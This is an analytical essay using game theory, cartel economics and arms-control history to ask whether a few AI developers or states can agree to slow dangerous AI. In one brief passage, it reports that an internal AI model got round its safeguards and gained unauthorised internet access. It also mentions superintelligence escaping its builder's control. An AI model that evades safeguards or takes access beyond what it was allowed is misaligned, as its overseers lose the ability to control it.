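# Can a few powerful actors agree to refrain from a dangerous technology, and is it easier than agreement among many?

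## What it means to refrain, and who counts as few

A restraint agreement is an understanding, written or tacit, by which rivals forgo, cap or slow something that each of them could do alone. States have made such agreements about weapons, firms about how much to produce, and scientists about experiments they thought too risky. Each party gets only the others' inaction, which is hard to observe and easy to reverse.

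Suppose that a few firms or governments, say five, could each build the same dangerous technology within a few years. Each would gain from being the only one to have it. Each suspects that the technology could do lasting harm to its builder as well as to bystanders. Each also fears that if it holds back, another will go ahead. Can a group of that size agree to refrain, and would agreement be easier than in a group of fifty or two hundred?

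Leading AI developers have recently called in public for such an agreement. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI capabilities, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, renewed the call on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the intervening eleven weeks.

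### Degrees and forms of restraint

The strictest way to refrain is not to build the technology at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every task). The ban would last until the public wants the technology and scientists broadly agree that developers can make it safely, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). A less strict option is a cap, which allows development up to a limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, and raising the limit as confidence in safety techniques grows.

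A party that slows down may still develop the technology, but later. AI companies call this pacing, and Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, states that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes two small instances from November. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors. A party can also build the technology but keep it off the market or out of its arsenal.

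The milder degrees leave more of the danger in place. Keeping a technology in the laboratory removes most of the harm if that harm comes from what customers or soldiers do with it, but much less if the technology can do damage from inside the laboratory. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's pause in September followed an incident in which an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Even a full stop may not be enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the risk as depending on how far the best existing system is ahead of safety work, so firms that stop today still face the risk until safety catches up. The milder degrees are also quicker to reverse, because a party that has never built the technology may need years to break its word, while one with a finished system in storage may need only hours.

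The understanding can take several forms, which differ mainly in who can hold a party to account. Rivals may hold back tacitly, each watching the others. They may make public pledges, as Anthropic did when it promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Courts can enforce a contract between firms, but competition law forbids many contracts in which rivals agree to produce less. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government support, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggests limited exemptions from antitrust law.

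States can sign treaties, but no higher authority can make and enforce international law. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) begins his analysis from this point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The strong can also impose restraint on the weak, by embargo or by threat. A state can negotiate with a rival and restrain it by law at the same time. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

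### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether rivals can agree to any of this depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both refrain, both build, it builds alone, or it refrains alone. The table uses two parties, which is enough to show this. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and a higher number means a better outcome for that party.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
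| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. A does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the game is played only once, trust doesn't help, because even a party certain that its rival will refrain does better by building.

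If the lone builder's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A still prefers to build when B builds, by 1 to 0, but now prefers to refrain when B refrains, by 3 to 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if each stays at his post, though any of them can spoil the hunt by leaving to chase a rabbit. Mutual restraint is both players' first choice, but mutual building is stable too, because neither wants to refrain alone. Jervis lists reasons a hunter might doubt companions who want the stag as much as he does: one of them may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may himself distrust somebody else. A hunter who voices such doubts makes the others more likely to leave.

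How sure A must be that B will refrain depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B refraining. Refraining then brings A 3*p* on average and building brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so refraining is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. (In the prisoner's dilemma, refraining brings 3*p* and building brings 1 + 3*p*, so no value of *p* is high enough.) If A gets −8 instead of 0 when it alone refrains, because a rival's lead would be ruinous, it must be more than 90 per cent sure that B will refrain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses a matrix of this kind, cautions against relying on anything but the order of the numbers. The order determines which game the parties are in, but how much assurance they need depends on the distances between the numbers, which nobody can measure well.

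The belief that a technology could cause a disaster that harms its builder too can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose each party thinks that if anybody builds, there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that lowers every party's payoff by 20, an expected loss of 2. The lone builder's payoff then falls from 4 to 2. The disaster would also harm those who refrained, so the lone refrainer's payoff falls from 0 to −2, and the payoff when both build falls from 1 to −1. The payoffs are now ranked as in the assurance game, and A still needs to be at least one-half confident that B will refrain. If the chance of disaster is one in twenty, the lone builder gets 3, the same as from mutual restraint. Below that chance, the parties are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Two governments with the same interests and laboratories can therefore be in different games if their advisers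 disagree about the chance of disaster.

In this calculation, refraining alone is never worthwhile, however great the danger, because a rival who builds creates the full risk anyway. But if a second builder adds enough to the danger, a party will refrain whatever the other does.

Much of the dispute about an AI race depends on these rankings. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the view that one's own country should race, and says that this view treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' premises but argue that they support restraint. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower the armed forces of other great powers. But a system that strong would be a mortal threat to its own builder if it escaped control, and rivals who saw it coming would have reason to attack before it was finished.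 Informed states that want above all to survive would then prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to. This argument has little force for anyone who expects AI to bring military advantages gradually, since rivals could then keep up.

Fudenberg and Koh get a similar division in a model of two firms that care only about profit, not about survival or the public. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm can do better by changing course alone), but lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. In a middle range, both are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. When the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

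The firms in that model agree on the hazard, but real rivals may not. Suppose A thinks the danger is real, so that building alone is worth 2 to it, while B thinks the danger is exaggerated and values building alone at 4. B will build whatever A does. Knowing this, A will build too, because when B builds, building is worth 1 to A and refraining is worth 0. One sceptic is therefore enough to bring back the race. A will also build if it isn't sure B is a sceptic but thinks it more likely than not.

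Actors can differ in position as well as in beliefs. Roussel and colleagues model two states, one ahead of the other, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions both pause, under others both race, and under others each would pause if it were sure its rival would too. Under still others, the leader pauses because it has much to lose and a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only hope of catching up. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, and Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure themselves, informed by surveys of AI researchers. But the laggard's temptation to race does not depend on that exact figure, and a symmetrical table like the one above does not show it.

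Jervis recalls the American debate about a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about the 0 in the table, the payoff of the party that refrains alone. Opponents of the programme thought the country's margin of safety was so large that a Russian lead would not endanger it, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the bomb first. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would follow if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it favoured building.

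A party's incentives may also differ between a halt and a slowdown. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. The first is a reason not to stop alone, but the other two are reasons not to stop even if everybody else did. A party moved mainly by those two prefers mutual building to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock, and assurances about its rivals will not change its mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, there is nothing to negotiate about a halt, but there may be about a slowdown, which Amodei does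 want.

### Who counts as a party

The size of a group depends on whether one counts capable actors or signatories. Capable actors are the states, firms or laboratories that could build the technology themselves within the period in question. Signatories are those who have signed a statement or agreement, and a long list of them may include no capable actor. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on ways to slow automated AI research, listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories. Some were influential, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. But the signatories were individuals, and the statement committed no company to slow down. A treaty can have the same weakness when a hundred governments promise not to build a weapon that none of them could build.

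The minimum sufficient group is the smallest set of actors who would be better off refraining together even if nobody else joined them. The economist Thomas Schelling called its size *k*. Suppose eight firms could build the technology and *k* is five. If only four hold back, they give up more than they gain in safety, so they would do better to resume. Five firms benefit from holding back whatever the other three do. If one reckless firm could cause the whole harm alone, *k* may be as high as eight, and any firm could then make the agreement fail by staying out.

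An agreement can be small by one of these counts and large by another. A pact between two governments has two signatories, but if ten companies under their jurisdiction can build the technology, the managers of all ten have to comply. In comparing small groups with large ones, the most important count is the number of capable actors whose restraint the agreement needs, and "few" means roughly two to ten of them.

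### Three tests

A restraint agreement has to pass three tests. The first is whether the parties can reach it. Each must prefer mutual restraint to no restraint and have some reason to think the others do too, and they must all agree on a line that each can recognise. This is difficult even among companies in one country. OpenAI, for example, complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

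A party breaches an agreement to refrain when it does, openly or secretly, what the agreement forbids. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) gives weight to what he calls recognition and control capabilities, starting with the ability to tell whether others are cooperating or defecting. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, without a higher authority to compel them.

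An agreement among a few actors may not be enough if outsiders, meaning other capable or nearly capable actors, have not joined. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, an outsider could catch up with the leaders during a fairly short pause. Even if two leaders fully kept their agreement, a third firm could overtake them. Including that firm would solve this problem, but it would also add another party to persuade and monitor.

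An agreement can pass all three tests and still be bad. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects to Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, a set of rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. A cartel of incumbents might be easy to form, durable and hard for newcomers to undermine, and each of these strengths could make the public worse off.

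## How a few parties can hold one another to a bargain

Two rivals in the prisoner's dilemma above will both build if they face the choice only once. If they face it every year, each can make its restraint depend on what the other has done. Suppose both follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger, under which each refrains until the other builds, and then builds every year after that. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3 a year. A party that breaks it gets 4 in the first year, while its rival is still refraining, and 1 in every later year, so it gains 1 once and loses 2 every year after that.

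Whether the breach is worthwhile depends on how much the party cares about those later years. The discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. A payoff of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 here. The yearly loss of 2 starts next year, so its present value is 2*d*/(1 − *d*). If *d* is at least one third, this loss is at least as large as the gain of 1, and the agreement is self-enforcing.

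Like impatience, the risk that there will be no next round lowers *d*. A government may fall, a firm may go bankrupt, or a new invention may make the matter irrelevant. If a party with a discount factor of 0.95 sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the rounds will end, it will weigh the future as though the factor were 0.855.

### The number of parties and the speed of detection

The standard example of such a bargain is a cartel. Suppose *n* firms sell an identical product at identical cost and agree to charge the monopoly price. Together they earn *M* in each period, so each gets *M*/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns almost *M*, until the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything. If they respond after one period, cheating is worth *M* and keeping the agreement is worth (*M*/*n*)/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor. For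 keeping the agreement to be at least as good as cheating, *d* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten.

The others can't respond to a price cut until they notice it. If that takes *L* periods, the cheat earns *M* in each of them, which is worth *M*(1 − *d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*) in total. The condition then becomes *d*ᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Parties | Lowest discount factor, lag of 1 period | Lowest discount factor, lag of 4 periods | Longest lag if the discount factor is 0.95 |
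|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 13 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 7 periods |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 2 periods |

Two firms that take four periods to notice a breach need more patience than five firms that notice at once (0.84 against 0.80). A very small group whose members can't see what the others are doing may therefore be harder to hold together than a larger, more transparent one.

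Some of this does not apply to weapons or other dangerous technologies. The number of members matters in the cartel because they divide a fixed profit, so each new member leaves the others with less to lose and more to gain by cheating. Safety isn't divided that way. If restraint is worth 1 a period to each party however many take part, and a breach is worth *g* a period until the others respond, the condition is *d*ᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/*g*, which does not depend on *n*. A larger group may still be harder to watch or to bring to an agreement, but the figures in the table don't measure those difficulties.

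Retaliation also differs between firms and states. A firm can match a price cut overnight, but a government that discovers a rival's secret weapons programme may need years to build its own, which delays punishment just as slow detection does. Punishing the breach may also mean building what the agreement was meant to prevent, which can endanger the punisher. And while firms can end a price war by going back to the old price, states can't fully undo an arms race because they still know how to make the weapons.

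### Secret cheating and false alarms

Stigler's classic paper *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats policing a cartel agreement as a problem of information. Once the other members know of a price cut they will match it, so a cheat gains only while the cut is secret. Stigler argued that where detection is slow or incomplete, the members must either set a price only a little above the competitive one, so that cheating is hardly worth the trouble, or limit the agreement to dealings they can police.

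Cheating that involves many people is hard to hide. Suppose a rival has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding out about each secret discount. A firm that gives 100 discounts then has a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that gives 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price when selling to small shops and to undercut it when selling to a few large buyers. Governments that open sealed bids in public are ideal customers for a cartel, because every member can see what the others bid.

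A firm usually doesn't see a rival's discount, only that customers have left, which they also do for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 can't conclude much, since luck alone produces a result at least that bad about one time in twelve. A player who loses 400 rounds in 1,000, when 300 would be normal, can be sure that something is wrong, but only after taking those losses.

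Stigler calculated how much a cheating firm could gain before its rivals ought to suspect it. In a market of ten firms and 100 customers, where nine in ten customers normally stay with their supplier, a cheat could raise its sales by 5.4 per cent at the expense of any one rival, or by about 50 per cent in all. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the total would fall to 28.9 per cent, though one of the firms supplying records may also be cheating. Without pooling, the total gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals, so a larger group has a harder task here, even if each member is just as patient.

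Stigler's evidence for all this was modest. In 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were about 5 per cent above average where there was one evening paper and 5 per cent below where there were two. Across 17 industries, profits seemed unrelated to concentration unless the four largest firms made more than about 80 per cent of the output. He acknowledged that such figures fit any theory in which more firms mean more competition. He also predicted that collusion would be less feasible where rivals have no clear common policy to agree on, and gave the direction of research as an example.

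Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) shows how firms can sustain a bargain when they can't tell cheating from bad luck. Each firm knows only its own output and the market price, which falls when another firm overproduces or when demand is weak. The firms agree to limit output and set a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce as ordinary competitors for a fixed time, then return to the agreed limits. A firm that overproduces slightly earns more at once but makes such a period of competition more likely. In equilibrium, these two effects balance at the agreed output, so no firm cheats.

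Price wars still break out, because demand is sometimes weak. Every firm can work out that nobody has cheated, but they fight the war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished and restraint would no longer pay. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

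In the model, all the firms also see the same price, and they cannot single out a suspect for punishment. States often can, for example with sanctions, so punishment does less harm to everybody else. But two governments may read the same intelligence differently, and then may disagree about whether there is anything to punish. A false alarm is also more serious when the punishment is an arms race, which the parties may be unable to call off after ten weeks. Waiting for stronger proof makes false alarms rarer but adds to the detection lag.

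They may also fail to punish a real breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. This is a critic's account, but in any repeated game a rival that expects no response loses nothing by cheating, however quickly the others find out.

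### When a breach wins a decisive lead

So far the others have always been able to punish a breach once they discovered it. A breach that wins a decisive lead takes that ability away. Suppose that mutual restraint pays each party 1 a period. A breach brings an immediate gain *g* and, with probability *q*, a decisive lead worth *W*. If the lead doesn't come, the others end their cooperation and the cheat gets nothing more. Restraint then holds only if

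1/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g* + *qW*.

With *d* = 0.9, *g* = 2 and *W* = 40, the left side is 10 and the right side is 2 + 40*q*, so the agreement holds only if *q* is at most 0.2. A longer detection lag raises *q*. If each period of undetected work carries a 5 per cent chance of reaching the decisive lead, *q* is about 0.19 with a lag of four periods and 0.23 with a lag of five, so one more period of secrecy breaks the agreement even if the immediate gain stays the same.

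Enough patience could always save the cartel's bargain, but it can't save this one if a decisive lead is likely enough, because a more patient party also puts a higher value on a lasting lead. When the discount factor *d* is 0.9, a lead that brings an endless payoff of 4 a period is worth 40. Raising *d* to 0.95 raises the left side to 20, which would make the highest tolerable *q* 0.45 if the lead were still worth 40. But the lead is now worth 80, so the highest tolerable *q* is only 0.225. It never rises above 0.25, however patient the party becomes.

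Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) describes the same problem without these numbers. Tit-for-tat, in which each side answers a breach in kind, may fail when current dealings shift power so much that later retaliation has no effect. One of his examples is factions trying to end a civil war by sharing power. Whichever faction gains control of the state may be able to cripple the others with a single breach, and the factions know this before they disarm.

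### Patience and hard bargaining

Fearon's main argument is about bargaining, the stage before enforcement. Parties can almost always write an agreement in more than one way, and they disagree about which is best. In his model, two states first hold out against each other, each hoping the other will accept the version it likes less. Both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. Once one gives in, they enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating is detected only after a delay.

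In that second stage, a state keeps the agreement if

*r* × lag ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

Here *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future (a low *r* means a high discount factor), *a* is what it gets per unit of time by cheating, *z* is what it gets by complying, and *c* is what it loses per unit of time once cooperation has collapsed. If *c* is 0 and *z* is *a*/*n*, this is the cartel condition again. An agreement is easier to enforce when states are patient, cheating is detected quickly, and the losses from a collapse are large. An even split also helps when two states are equally powerful, because the one with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

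In the first stage, however, patience delays agreement, because a patient state expects to enjoy better terms for a long time and loses less by waiting for them. Fearon gives an example in which the better terms are worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse ones and each state discounts the future by 10 per cent a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, the average delay is one year. In his formula, the delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it would be two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent.

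This result is less secure than the one about enforcement because it depends on there being only two possible agreements. If the parties can compromise between the two, they may settle at once. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no single answer when each side is unsure what the other would accept.

A third party can also make holding out riskier, since the others may make a deal without the holdout. During talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on the European common market, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. They could make that threat because they could go ahead without Britain. If a restraint agreement needs every capable actor, nobody can make such a threat, so each party can hold out as stubbornly as it could against a single rival.

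Fearon also warns against judging the obstacles to agreement by the negotiations that take place. Governments that expect cheating to go unseen have no reason to bargain seriously, so serious negotiations will mostly concern matters where enforcement looked manageable. To reduce this bias, he considers American and Soviet arms control over the whole of the 1950s and 1960s. He accepts that the Soviet refusal of inspectors limited what the two sides could agree on, but he thinks disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this to mean that the American government expected better terms later. Matthew Evangelista, whose history of the negotiations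 he draws on, concluded instead that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get.

### Inspection that gives too much away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give monitoring much more weight. They point out that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, which costs little compared with an arms race. They argue that states refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors would learn. A visit to check that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show the inspectors how to attack it.

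Coe and Vaynman model one state that may arm and another that may watch it, and they show in an appendix that similar results hold when both can arm. If spies and satellites are good enough to deter cheating, the two can agree without any inspections. If not, the inspected state has to give the other enough access to have a good chance of catching a breach. But if it gives too much, the other will learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep its word. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating and still safe for the inspected state.

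How much access the parties need depends on what they want to limit. A state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than a beginner, because a secret programme would succeed sooner. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less watching than a ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state whose rival already has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and an observer can tell them apart from civilian equipment.

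If inspections revealed whether a state was complying and nothing else, a deal would always be possible in this model, even if cheating quickly brought a decisive capability and the response was slow. This result differs from the limit on *q* above because Coe and Vaynman allow the watching state to reward the other for refraining, by conceding more of what they are disputing. Under perfect inspection, a state that cheats gains no more than it would by arming openly without an agreement, and the agreement saves both sides the cost of the race. A party within reach of a decisive lead may therefore refrain, but only if its rivals can offer enough in return and keep offering it.

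Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three settings, one of which is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. American intelligence had reportedly used earlier inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

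Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, and between the world wars the great powers limited them without inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, satellites made some limits possible without inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators dropped a plan for inspections anywhere at any time. They settled on narrower inspections, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

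These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspection arrangements would have saved. The Iraqi case also depends on what inspectors could have established while Saddam was in power. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that no inspection could prove that Iraq was not seeking weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group established the facts at modest cost. But that group worked after the invasion had toppled the regime, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have established earlier.

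Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside body could inspect both sides and report only whether they complied. Each side would have to trust it to report breaches and keep everything else secret. A state might not, given that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman also expect better sensors to help, and open societies to reach agreements with one another more easily, since each can learn more about the other without sending inspectors.

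Other scholars put less weight on monitoring. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, holds that the first question is why adversaries would negotiate at all. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes governments that used arms control to seek disarmament, stability, and advantage over their rivals. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government bent on superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, without paying for a race. This assumes that the two sides can agree on how much superiority the stronger one would have won in a race, but in Fearon's account of the 1950s, disagreement over terms was the main reason the race continued.

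## What changes in theory as the number of parties grows

Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two rivals have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and 190, roughly the number of states in the world, have 17,955. A single treaty with a single inspectorate avoids most of the separate negotiations, but each added government or board may still misread the others, want different terms or cheat. Money and organisation can reduce these difficulties. Theorists of collective action go further, arguing that the members of a large group may have no reason to refrain even when they all understand the problem and want the same outcome.

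### Who pays for a benefit that everyone shares

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the best-known version of this claim. It concerns collective goods, which nobody can withhold from other members of a group once someone has provided them. Safety from a dangerous technology is such a good if the danger would reach everyone.

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth 30 to the whole group. A member that receives half the benefit gains 15, so it will pay for the measure even if nobody helps. If the group has five equal members, each gains 6. None will pay alone, but two that split the cost would each be 1 better off. If the group has 100 equal members, each gains only 0.3, and at least 34 would have to split the cost for each of them to be better off.

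Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to pay its whole cost. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the others will notice if a member stops contributing. They may then stop too, and fear of this may keep everyone contributing. Olson thought such a group might or might not succeed. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts when it is missing and nobody has a reason to offer it. A latent group acts only if something rewards or punishes its members individually, as a union does when it can make membership compulsory. Two to ten rivals will nearly always form a privileged or an intermediate group, so on Olson's theory they may restrain themselves, though this isn't guaranteed.

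The member that gains most from a collective good may provide it alone, but it will provide too little. It stops when another unit would cost more than it would itself gain, ignoring the benefit to the others. The others already enjoy what it has paid for, so they add little or nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

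A large firm may also hold back on its own. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in an industry's output raises the price by 4 per cent, and production costs nothing. A firm with more than a quarter of the sales then gains by cutting its output, provided its rivals do not expand theirs. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, no firm would cut back unless the price were 250 times as sensitive to output. By the same reasoning, a developer that causes much of a danger and would suffer much of the harm may slow down without waiting for others.

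Whether outsiders can undermine an agreement depends on the group's goal. Firms that lobby for a lower tax welcome every new member, and a firm that refuses to help does the rest little harm. When the same firms try to raise their price by producing less, they want as few competitors as possible but need nearly all of the existing ones to take part, because a single firm outside the agreement can expand and take the gains unless its costs rise steeply as it grows. Each firm can therefore hold out for a larger share, and Olson expected the hardest bargaining in small groups of this kind. Restraint over a dangerous technology combines the two cases, because everyone benefits from the safety but whoever does not hold back gains the market or the military advantage.

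Larger groups are also harder to organise. Olson cites a study by the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while the others had 14. This is weak evidence that small groups are better at acting, since the bank may have kept a committee small because it wanted action from it. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, adds that whether a group is privileged or latent depends on politics, technology and culture as well as size.

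### The smallest group that gains by acting

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought Olson had confused the size of a group with the question of whether some part of it would gain by acting. The outcome depends on the size of that part, Schelling's *k*. In the example of the safety measure, *k* is 1 when one member gets half the benefit, 2 when there are five equal members and 34 when there are 100. A group of 200 with a *k* of 3 is more likely to act than a group of eight in which all eight must take part.

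In that example, *k* rises from 2 to 34 because more members share a fixed benefit of 30. If each member gained 6 whether the group had five members or 100, *k* would stay at 2. Safety, unlike a cartel's profit, usually isn't divided among members, so one of Olson's reasons for expecting large groups to fail doesn't apply to it. Another reason still applies: once *k* members are acting, the rest can benefit without acting themselves.

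### Why three states sign and seven stay out

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett models how many states would join a treaty if each were free to stay out. States first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to hold back, based on what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders decide separately. Barrett assumes that signatories keep their word, so cheating does not affect the result.

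In a model with ten identical states, each state that refrains loses 1 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 0.4. A state that refrains alone has a net loss of 0.6, so without a treaty none does. If all ten refrained, each would gain 4 and lose 1, for a net gain of 3.

Two states would not gain from a treaty, because each would give up 1 and get only 0.8 in return. With three signatories, each gets 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. The seven states outside the treaty also get 1.2 but give up nothing.

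The three stay in, although each would rather be one of the seven outside. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. Each signatory therefore knows that the agreement depends on it. David Hume, in a passage that Olson quotes, gave the same explanation for why two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow. Each sees that if he fails to do his part, the whole project ends. Among a thousand neighbours, Hume wrote, each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

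The treaty does not need a fourth state. That state would get 0.6 by joining (1.6 minus its cost of 1), but it already gets 1.2 by staying out. A treaty among all ten would unravel for the same reason. Each member would get 3, but a state that left would get 3.6 from the restraint of the other nine, who would still find it worthwhile to continue.

The stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each state. Here that ratio is 2.5, so the treaty has three members. The total number of states doesn't enter the calculation, so the treaty would still have three members in a world of 190 such states. The table shows the result for ten states as the benefit varies and the cost stays at 1.

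| Benefit to each state when one state holds back | States in the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 16 | 80 |

Barrett concludes that nearly every state will take part only when there is little to gain from it. As restraint becomes more valuable, fewer states are needed to make it worthwhile. The treaty's share of the possible gain falls from all of it to a fifth, but the amount it captures rises from 1 to 16. A treaty between two states about a grave danger can therefore do more good than a universal treaty about a slight one, even though it leaves most of the grave danger in place.

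Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that a dilemma with three players is very different from one with two. Suppose that holding back costs a state 1 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.6. Two states on their own will both hold back, because each gets 0.2 by doing so and nothing if either refuses. If there is a third state, the treaty still has only two members, because the third would get 0.8 by joining and gets 1.2 by staying out. In this model, two states can always reach full cooperation, while three may fail to.

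A state whose participation is essential can also hold out for better terms, a possibility the model leaves out. Olson raised this problem against the suggestion that a large group could provide a collective good by asking everyone to pledge at once, with the plan going ahead only if all agreed. Every member's pledge would then be decisive, so any member could hold out for a bribe.

### Whether a large group would carry out its threats

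In Barrett's model, states settle the treaty once and for all. If they instead meet year after year and are patient enough, a group of any size can in principle keep an agreement, because each state can threaten to abandon restraint for good if any other breaks it. Barrett objects that a large group would not carry out the threat, because doing so would hurt its members too much.

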